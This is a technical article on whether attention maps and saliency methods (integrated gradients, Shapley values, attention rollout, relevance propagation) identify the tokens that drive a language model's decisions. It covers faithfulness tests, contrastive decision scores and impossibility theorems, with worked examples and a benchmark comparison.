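# Whether attention maps and saliency maps identify the tokens that drive a model's decisions

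## Attention maps, saliency maps and what it means for a token to drive a decision

Attention maps and saliency maps both colour a text to show which parts of it mattered to a language model's output. They assign a number to every token (the unit of text that the model reads and writes, a word or a piece of one) and display it as a shade. Developers use them to check, for instance, that a classifier relies on the evidence in a document rather than on incidental wording. The two maps show different quantities, and neither is defined to measure whether changing a token would change the model's decision, which is what most people want to know when they look at one.

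### One attention head, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, at each position in the text. At the start, this vector encodes only the token at that position. In each layer, attention heads add information from other positions, and a feedforward network adds the result of a computation on the position's own vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole model as this running sum. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and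 dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model then draws the next token from these probabilities.

Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another, so it is natural to look there for the tokens that mattered. Take one head at work at position $t$, where the vector is $h_t$. The head multiplies $h_t$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_t$. With a second matrix it computes a key $k_i$ for each position $i$ up to and including $t$ (a model that writes from left to right blocks the later ones). The dot product of query and key measures how well they match. The head divides this by the square root of $d$, the length of the key, so that long vectors do not produce huge scores, and a softmax over the positions gives the attention weights:

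$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A third matrix produces a value vector $v_i$ at each position, which is the content that the position has to pass on. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to $h_t$:

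$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i\Big) W_O$$

An attention map shows only the attention weights $a_{t,i}$. A token's contribution also depends on its value vector $v_i$ and the output matrix $W_O$, which is one reason a token can receive a large weight and contribute little. Some positions, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention regardless of the text. Whoever makes the map also has to choose which weights to show. The encoder of the 2017 translation model has six layers of eight heads, so it produces 48 maps of the same sentence, each with a row for every position.

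Vaswani and colleagues already hoped that attention would make models easier to interpret, and they printed examples of heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. Bastings and Filippova (2020) object in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention weights describe a single point in the computation. By the time a head in a middle layer reads position $i$, earlier heads may have mixed content from other tokens into the vector there, but the attention map still assigns the weight to the token at position $i$.

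### Scores for a single output

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines a saliency map as one score per input position for a single prediction, with a sign if the method separates the tokens that pushed the prediction up from those that pushed it down. The scores may come from gradients, from perturbations of the input, or from rules that propagate relevance backwards through the layers. The easiest to understand is the leave-one-out score, which is the model's output on the full text minus its output on the text without token $i$. Bastings and Filippova see no reason to prefer attention weights when a developer wants to know which tokens mattered to a prediction, because saliency methods cover the whole path from input to output. Their argument concerns what these methods are meant to measure, not how well a given map does so, and they list several known failures.

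### Why this answer and not that one

The tokens that drive a model's output depend on which alternative the output is compared with, so no single list of tokens explains it. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the text "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". An ordinary saliency map for "barking" tends to score "from" highest, because "from" calls for a verb in -ing, but that would equally support "crying" or "walking". A contrastive map scores tokens by how much they favour "barking" over a chosen alternative. It highlights "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when the alternative is "walking". Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) make the same point about classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. They argue that an input feature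 supports one label against another, so an explanation should name both labels.

The quantity to explain is therefore a difference. For an input $x$, a chosen answer $A$ and an alternative $B$, with logits $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, the decision score is

$$D(x) = \ell_A(x) - \ell_B(x)$$

The score $D$, the logit of $A$ minus the logit of $B$, is positive when the model ranks $A$ above $B$. The ratio of their probabilities is $e^{D}$, so a score of 2 makes $A$ about 7.4 times as probable as $B$. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. In the standard test case "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" captures the choice between the two people and ignores whatever led the model to expect a name. If the answers are several tokens long, the sum of each answer's token log-probabilities can replace its logit.

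The same increase of 2 in a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Probability is easier to read than the logit difference, but the choice between them affects which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, copied internal vectors between runs of GPT-2 XL on factual questions and measured how the effect spread over the tokens. Their ratio for the last token of the subject was 4.33 with probability as the score and 1.22 with the logit difference. When they instead corrupted the prompt by adding noise, in the same model, the ratio was 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with the logit difference.

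The logit difference falls both when $A$ loses support and when $B$ gains it, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately as well. A change that damages the model and flattens its predictions will also shrink the difference towards zero, which looks like the loss of important evidence if the difference is the only measure.

### Replacing a token

With a decision score in hand, "drive" can have a definition that an experiment can settle. A token drives a decision if replacing it in a stated way changes the decision score or the chosen action. For token $i$ and replacement $r$, the effect on the score is

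$$\Delta_i(r) = D(x) - D(x_{i \to r})$$

where $x_{i \to r}$ is the same input with $r$ in place of token $i$. Deletion counts as a replacement by nothing, and $\Delta_i$ is then the leave-one-out score.

The definition should specify the replacement token because the result depends on it. If "Mary" replaces the second "John" in the sentence about the milk, the correct completion becomes "John" and the decision reverses. If "Alice" replaces it, no name occurs twice, so neither "John" nor "Mary" is the better answer. The first replacement tests which name the model treats as the giver, and the second tests whether the model uses the repetition at all. A replacement can also fail to reveal part of what drives a decision. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". The swap exposes whatever distinguishes the two politicians, but not why the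 model answers with a country, since both prompts require one.

Very often the experimenter only wants to remove the token, and the replacement has no meaning of its own. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compare five ways of doing this: deleting the token from the text, setting its vector to zeros, putting a placeholder token in its position, averaging the model's predictions over likely substitutes, and blocking attention to it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over three such methods, which hides any disagreement between them.

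None of these replacements is a neutral stand-in for a missing word. Hase and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, someone replaces it with the placeholder, which was not in the dictionary. The classifier's prediction for the placeholder therefore depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers with which training began, and every importance score is a comparison with that arbitrary prediction. Hase and colleagues concede that, in a single trained model, the replacement did cause the change in the output. But they object that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, when here it depends on an arbitrary prediction.

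Whether a token counts as driving a decision also depends on whether the test measures the decision score or the chosen action. Suppose the score is 3 and three tokens each contribute 1.2 to it. Removing any one of them leaves 1.8 and the same answer, so a test that records only the action shows no effect from any token. If the score is instead 1, with the same three contributions and more evidence against the answer, removing any one of the three leaves -0.2 and flips the action. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of both errors for internal components: a yes-or-no measure can miss real contributors that do not cross the threshold, and it can attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to cross it. They prefer a continuous score while one is still searching for causes. But the action is what has consequences, and someone investigating a refused loan or a deleted file will want to know whether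 it would have changed, so it is sensible to report both. If the model samples its answers, a change in the action means a change in how often it occurs over repeated runs.

Even the continuous leave-one-out score can miss influential tokens when they are redundant. If a prompt states the decisive fact twice and either statement is enough, both statements get a score near zero, because deleting one leaves the other in place. Ferrando and colleagues write that when removing a token leaves the logit or probability unchanged, one concludes that the token has no influence. That conclusion is wrong for redundant tokens, whose influence shows only when they are removed together.

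### Faithful and plausible

A map is faithful if its scores match what the model depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept confusing the two, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because the judge will act on it.

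Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to say which tokens it used, they would not need the map. Human labels of the right evidence are also unsuitable as a test, because a model may reach its answer from the wrong evidence, and a faithful map must show that too. Even if people do better work with the map than without it, the map may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though the map's scores were random.

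Some of the evidence for contrastive maps fails this strict rule. Yin and Neubig tested their maps on sentences in which grammar fixes the answer, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves", and checked whether the map ranked the decisive word ("teenagers") near the top. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar open model, contrastive maps did better overall than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. This result is encouraging, but it assumes that the models use the word a grammarian would point to. The logic of the question is a stronger reason to use a contrast than this result is.

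Erasing tokens can test a map without relying on human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a coloured text as a claim about which parts of the input the model relied on. If the claim is right, erasing tokens with high scores should change the decision, and erasing those with low scores should not. They note that such tests assume each token contributes independently of the others, but they do not endorse that assumption. It can fail when a text states a fact twice, because erasing one statement may not change the decision even if the model relied on the fact. They also expect no map to pass everywhere. They call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model, task or kind of input.

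Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this into a definition with two conditions. They work at Guide Labs and wrote it alongside Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their first condition is agreement: the scores must predict the effects of interventions. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output's logit and $\hat{\Delta}$ the change that the scores imply, worked out before anyone runs the altered input, then

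$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

for every intervention in a stated family, where $\xi$ is a tolerance fixed in advance. The second condition is validity: the interventions must be ones that the model was trained to handle. Steerling-8B meets masked tokens throughout its training, so masking a token gives it a familiar kind of input. By this standard, Madsen and colleagues argue, the usual methods on ordinary models come with no guarantee. Gradients measure the effect of an infinitesimal change, which need not agree with the effect of removing a word, and overwriting a token with zeros or random material fails on validity.

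A company that sells interpretability by design has an interest in such a verdict, but the validity condition does not rest only on the company's claims. Hase and colleagues had reached much the same view five years earlier. Their remedy was also to show the model inputs with missing tokens during training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The token scores of Madsen and colleagues are the measured effects of masking one token at a time, so the agreement condition holds automatically for single tokens. It tests the scores only when they have to predict something new, such as the effect of masking two tokens at once. If a map gives two tokens scores of 1.5 and 1.0, and one reads the scores as a sum, masking both should lower the logit by 2.5. If the logit falls by 1.6, the error is 0.9, and whether the map passes depends on the tolerance. For a decision between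 two answers, the decision score can replace the single logit.

Most people who have an attention or saliency map cannot retrain the model it came from. They can still get close to a valid test of the map by replacing tokens with other ordinary text, such as one name with another or one landmark with another. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this tends to keep the input more like the text the model was trained on than blanking tokens out does.

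### The order of work

The definitions suggest an order for checking a map, roughly from the easiest checks to the most demanding. The first step is to specify the decision, meaning which answer, against which alternative, and at which position in the text. The second is to find out what the map's scores measure, because that determines what they can be expected to predict. The third is to remove or replace the highlighted tokens, and to do the same to some low-scoring tokens for comparison. If the map shows attention, one can also change the attention weights while keeping the tokens fixed, which tests the route a token's influence takes and not just the token as its source. The next step is to test the method that produced the map on cases where the experimenter planted the answer and therefore knows it. Finally, activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into another,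 can show where a token's influence travels inside the model.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tested attention maps by intervening on a small transformer with three layers and two heads per layer. The model had to combine two numbers and then bring in a third, using six internal vectors in place of written steps. In the attention maps, several heads at the answer position put high weight on the third number. The researchers corrupted that number and copied in vectors from a correct run. Copying at the answer position after the second layer restored all of the lost accuracy, while copying at the six intermediate positions restored none, which fits the direct route that the maps suggested. But when they blocked attention from the answer position to the six intermediate positions and the two markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8 percent, because the result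 of combining the first two numbers had been arriving that way. The third number did drive the answer, as the maps suggested, but treating it as the whole explanation would miss the contribution of the first two.

An agent acts many times during a task, and each action and its result become part of the text the model reads next, so the token that drove a bad action may have appeared many steps earlier. In a modular agent, which is built from several interacting parts, that token may be in the input to a different part from the one that acted.

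## Computing a map and knowing what its scores measure

Two maps of the same sentence can differ and both be correct, because they may measure different things. A map may show the share of attention each token receives, the gradient of the decision score with respect to each token, or the effect of deleting each token.

### Averaging the attention weights

A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer has $LH$ attention weights for each pair of positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that makes 1,024. The usual way to get a single map out of them is to take the average:

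$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(l,h)}_{t,i}$$

Here $t$ is the position at which the model chooses the next token, and $\bar a_i$ is the average share of attention from position $t$ to position $i$. The map takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the weights anyway. But fast implementations such as FlashAttention do not store the weights, so the developer has to recompute them.

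The average counts every head equally, even those unrelated to the answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, a report of an American football match and asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances the model mentioned in its reply. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated parts of the report. The average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

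Depth causes a second error, the mixing of tokens that Bastings and Filippova pointed out. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how much this matters in a small six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker, recorded the effect on the probability of the correct class, and compared the ranking of the tokens by this effect with their ranking by attention. The rank correlation was 0.69 for the first layer, between -0.11 and 0.10 for the next three, and 0.29 for the last. A map of layer 1 would therefore have been fairly good for finding the tokens that mattered, but a map of layer 3 would have been useless.

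### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. In each layer it averages the heads into one matrix $\bar A^{(l)}$, whose row $t$ holds the weights from position $t$. It then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because every position keeps its own vector and adds the heads' output to it, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

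The entry $R_{t,i}$ sums the products of the weights along every path by which content could have travelled from token $i$ to position $t$. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computing the map takes on the order of the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens in operations.

In their six-layer model, rollout from the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the replacement scores, while raw weights had 0.29. The improvement nearly vanished in DistilBERT, a larger language model tuned to classify sentiment. There they compared the maps with gradients instead, and the correlation was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

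Those models let every position attend to the whole sentence, but in a model that generates text from left to right, rollout is biased towards early tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. A two-token example shows why. Suppose the second position gives 0.4 of its attention to the first and 0.6 to itself in every layer, while the first can attend only to itself. After mixing in the identity, the second position takes 0.2 from the first and keeps 0.8. Two layers give the first token a score of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$ for the second position. After $L$ layers the score is $1 - 0.8^L$, which is 0.74 for six layers and more than 0.999 for 32. The first token gets nearly the whole score even though the second position gives it less than half of its attention in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that each position can see before applying rollout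 to such a model.

The equal split between attention and identity is also an assumption. A head's output may be much larger or smaller than the vector it is added to, and rollout ignores this difference, along with the value vectors and the feedforward networks. Some variants do weight attention by the length of the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the model's internal vectors evolve.

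Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from each token to the output. In the middle layers, it agreed with their replacement scores somewhat better than rollout did, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the depth and the fourth power of the length. For 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, it takes roughly $10^{15}$ operations, compared with about $3 \times 10^7$ for rollout. *AtMan* (2023) dismisses it as too computationally demanding for large language models.

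Neither averaging nor rollout uses the decision score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to image classifiers, notes that rollout estimates a contribution to the position the classifier reads, regardless of which class the model predicts. For the sentence about John, Mary and the milk, each method therefore gives the same map whether the output being explained is "Mary" or "John", so the map cannot show why the model preferred one to the other.

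### Learning how much each head should count

Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the attention weights but stop treating the heads as equals. Their method, Attribution with Attention or AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for every head. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a^{(l,h)}_s$$

where $a^{(l,h)}_s$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the source while the model writes its answer, summed over the tokens of the source and averaged over the tokens of the answer.

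To fit the coefficients, the researchers removed a random selection of tokens from each of 2,000 examples 32 times. Each token had an even chance of removal, and they removed it by blocking attention to it in every layer and head. Each time, they recorded the probability that the model would still produce its original sentence. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the logits of those probabilities. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only has to be done once. Each new map then takes less than half the computation of one run, even when the developer has to recompute the weights.

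On news summaries and question answering, AT2 did about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each example, which needed at least 32 runs per example. This was true even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average performed badly. Coefficients learned from a generic set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, so a developer doesn't need to repeat the training for each use.

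AT2's scores predict the effect of removal, so they come much closer than raw attention to the definition of driving a decision. But correlation does not depend on scale, so a score of 2 does not mean that the logit would fall by 2. AT2 is also limited by its use of attention weights. If the answer is a single token, these all come from the last position of the prompt and are the same whichever token the model writes. AT2's formula therefore gives "Mary" and "John" identical maps. Attention Bias Optimization, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), instead searches separately for the changes in attention that make each output more probable.

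### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of the decision score measures how fast $D$ changes as the vector of a token changes. If $e_i$ is the vector that encodes token $i$ at the start of the model, the gradient is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial D}{\partial e_i}$$

The gradient $g_i$ has as many entries as $e_i$, often thousands, and two methods are commonly used to reduce them to one score. Adding up their absolute values gives the size of the gradient but no sign. Multiplying the gradient by the input, $e_i \cdot g_i$, gives a signed score, which estimates how far $D$ would fall if the token's vector went to zero. One forward pass and one backward pass produce the scores for every token. Using a contrast requires no extra passes, since one differentiates $D$ instead of a single logit.

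The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as the input goes to zero. It often does not, especially when the input contains more evidence than the model needs, a condition researchers call saturation. For example, the function $\min(1, x)$ has a slope of zero at $x = 2$, although setting $x$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this by adding up the slope along a path. The path starts from a baseline $b$, an input meant to stand for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the real input $x$:

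$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial D\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For text, each $x_i$ is one entry of a token's vector, and the token's score is the sum of its entries' scores. In practice, implementations approximate the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the path, which takes $m$ forward and backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by two axioms, which *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* restates. Sensitivity requires that a feature get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their predictions differ, and that a feature get zero if the function does not depend on it. Implementation invariance requires that two networks get equal scores if their outputs are equal for all inputs.

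The plain gradient violates the sensitivity axiom, for example on $\min(1,x)$. Integrated gradients satisfy it, but their scores depend on the baseline. Any token whose vector equals the baseline's gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. If the baseline is a row of padding tokens, for example, a padding token in the input always scores zero. The points between the baseline and the input are also vectors that correspond to no word, so the model's behaviour there may have little to do with how it processes text.

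### Removing tokens, singly and in groups

The leave-one-out score $\Delta_i$ requires no calculus and takes one extra run of the model per token. It misses redundant tokens, and removing a token can leave unnatural text.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the odd text by averaging over what the token might have been. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token in position $i$ is

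$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(w \mid p_{-i})\, P(r \mid p_{i \to w})}$$

where $w$ runs over the whole vocabulary, $p_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in position $i$, and $P(w \mid p_{-i})$ is the probability of finding $w$ there given the rest of the prompt. The model supplies this probability through Bayes' rule. If the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original token and 0.2 on average over the substitutes, the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The prompt keeps its length, and implausible substitutes count for little.

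A predictable token gets a low score, even if swapping it for another word would reverse the answer. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99 percent certain, the original text makes up almost all of the average in the denominator, and the score cannot exceed about 0.01. The sum also has one term for every entry in the vocabulary, so it is slow to compute in full.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the tokens are the players. Write $D(S)$ for the decision score when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ tokens in the set $N$, the Shapley value of token $i$ is

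$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[D(S \cup \{i\}) - D(S)\big]$$

This value is the average change in the score when token $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the tokens can be added one at a time. Unlike the leave-one-out score, it gives credit to a token that matters only when others are missing. But computing it requires scoring many fragments that nobody would write, and the number of fragments doubles with each additional token, passing a million at 20 tokens.

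SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of fragments of the input, and the related method LIME fits a simple model to altered copies of the input. *AtMan* estimates that either method takes several hundred thousand model runs, which is impractical for a large model. Some methods of this kind need far fewer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 random removals to fit a separate linear model to each example.

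### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it backwards through the layers. Suppose a unit $j$ adds up its inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$. The simplest rule passes the unit's relevance $R_j$ back in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5 of that relevance. Repeating this split down to the input gives every token a share of the output and takes about as much compute as a gradient. Attribution graphs extend this approach to a model's internal features.

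A transformer also multiplies quantities together, and the rule for sums does not cover products. If a unit computes $x_1 x_2$, one can treat $x_1$ as a fixed weight and give all the relevance to $x_2$, or do the reverse, so the map depends on a choice that the model does not determine. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit. The method starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit, propagates it back to the input, and takes its dot product with each token's vector. Wherever one path carries content and another controls how much of it passes, a parameter divides the relevance between them. The paper settles on an even split. Across the settings it tested, attribution to input tokens worked best with 50 to 70 percent of the relevance on the content paths, while attribution to individual components inside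 the model worked best with only about 20 percent.

The softmax in the attention heads causes another difficulty. Jantsch and colleagues approximate it in a way that keeps the scores stable but loses some relevance, so the scores no longer add up to the logit. On 200 factual prompts, the average mismatch was 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the plain gradient.

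They also compared most of these methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each map, they twice measured the probability that remained for the correct answer, first with the highest-scoring tokens set to zero and then with only those tokens kept. The table gives the second result minus the first, accumulated over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a text | Sentiment of film reviews |
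|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | -3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Average attention beat integrated gradients on all three tasks, which the formulas alone would hardly suggest. Rollout did worse than random scores on the factual prompts, and the plain gradient did worse than random on the other two tasks. The method that Jantsch and colleagues were proposing got the best results. Setting vectors to zero gives the model inputs unlike any it saw in training. Average attention had also failed on Phi-3.5-mini, so its good results here may not carry over to another model.

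### Two redundant tokens, worked by hand

Take again the prompt that states the decisive fact twice. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when the corresponding token is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the decision score be

$$D(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

With both tokens present, the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1. A small change in either input leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. Deleting one token lowers the sum to 1, which leaves the score at 1, so the leave-one-out scores are also 0.

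Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero follow the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The sum is $2\alpha$, so the slope for each token is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 afterwards, and each integral is 0.5. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the tokens can be added. Whichever token is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. A straight-line fit to random removals gives the same result, because the average score is 1 with the first token present and 0.5 with it absent.

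All of these methods compute their scores correctly. The leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one token while keeping the other, and the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one token while the other stays fixed. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the total rise from 0 to 1 between the tokens. Someone deciding whether it is safe to cut one sentence from the prompt needs the zeros, but they would badly mislead someone looking for every place where the decisive fact occurs.

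The halves have their own weakness, which appears if the rule changes so that the model needs both tokens and $D = x_1 x_2$.

| Method | Either token is enough | Both tokens are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Deleting one token leaves the score unchanged in the first case and removes all of it in the second, yet integrated gradients and Shapley values are the same for both. Integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. If the path in the first case starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the score is already 1 there, and both tokens get an attribution of 0.

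### Completeness and the impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the decision score and its value at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = D(x) - D(b)$$

For integrated gradients, this holds because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change along it. For Shapley values, it holds because the tokens' contributions add up to the change from no tokens to all of them, whatever order the tokens are added in. If a method averages over several baselines, the average of the baselines' scores replaces $D(b)$. The gradient and leave-one-out scores are not complete. In the example, they sum to 0 when either token is enough and to 2 when both are necessary, although the change is 1 in each case.

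Completeness is useful for checking the arithmetic, since a sum that misses the target shows that the integral needs more points. It also makes a map look like a full account of the decision, even though in the example it erases the difference between the two rules. The scores must sum to 1 and the tokens play symmetrical parts, so each token gets a half under both rules.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is general. Scores from any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing for predicting what the model would do if a feature changed. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

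To put this in symbols, take a yes-or-no question about a model $f$ near an input $x$, such as whether raising one feature a little would raise the output. Let $h$ be any rule that looks only at the scores $\phi(f,x)$ and gives the probability of answering yes. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering correctly over all the models for which the truth is yes, and its specificity is the same for the models for which the truth is no. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy, then

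$$\text{sensitivity}(h) + \text{specificity}(h) \le 1$$

Answering yes at random with probability $q$ gives a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$, so it already reaches this bound.

Two models can behave in opposite ways near the input and still have identical scores. With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Let one model be $f(x) = x$. Let the other rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then fall steadily, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models get a score of 1, but a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second. A rule that uses only the score to predict the direction of this change must treat both models the same, so any prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same problem occurs with many features when a model adds up a separate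 function of each, because integrated gradients and Shapley values then score each feature in this way.

This result concerns the worst case. The scores may still be useful on trained models, and some evidence suggests that they are. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that linear scores can predict the effects of random removals well. However, the scores were derived from the same kind of removals, so this accuracy does not establish that they predict what happens when one name replaces another.

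The theorem does not cover every method or question. The gradient is not complete, and wherever it is not zero, it correctly predicts whether a small enough change will raise or lower the score. If the decision score is a weighted sum of the inputs, then with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values all agree and predict every change exactly. For any other model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can do better than many elaborate attribution methods. For example, someone who wants to know whether the model would still refuse a loan if the postcode were different can change the postcode and run the model again.

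*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes a different criticism, and whether it applies depends on what the map is for. Suppose one feature is a signal plus noise, a second feature is the same noise alone, and a model subtracts the second from the first. The second feature, called a suppressor, is statistically unrelated to the signal, yet gradients, relevance propagation, Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients can all give it a non-zero score. That score is wrong if the map is meant to show which features carry information about the signal, but correct if it is meant to show what drives the decision, because changing the suppressor changes the output.

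### What to record with a map

Each of these choices can change the map, so a map needs a note on how it was made. The note should first give the output token, its position in the text, and whether the scores explain a logit or a probability. It should then give the contrast, or record that the method cannot use one, as with rollout. Jantsch and colleagues found that explaining the target's logit alone misses components that suppress a competing answer. A score that includes the competitor would capture them.

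For any method that uses a baseline or replacement, the note should include it, along with the number of points on the path or of random removals. For an attention map, the note should list the layers and heads used, because the correlation varied so much between layers in Abnar and Zuidema's model.

Normalisation is easy to overlook. *GMAR* (2025) writes rollout as a product of $A + I$, without the factor of one half. This makes every entry $2^L$ times larger in a model with $L$ layers, or 4,096 times larger with 12 layers. The ranking of the tokens is unaffected, but the raw numbers are not comparable with those from the original formula. To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues rescale each method's scores to sum to one. This can distort signed scores. For example, 3 and -2.9 sum to 0.1, so rescaling turns them into 30 and -29.

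Finally, the note should include whether the colours show the sign of each score, because a map of absolute values shows evidence against the answer in the same colours as evidence for it. For the sentence about the milk, a sufficient note might be: logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" at the last position; integrated gradients with 50 points from a baseline of zero vectors; summed over each token's vector; signed, no rescaling.

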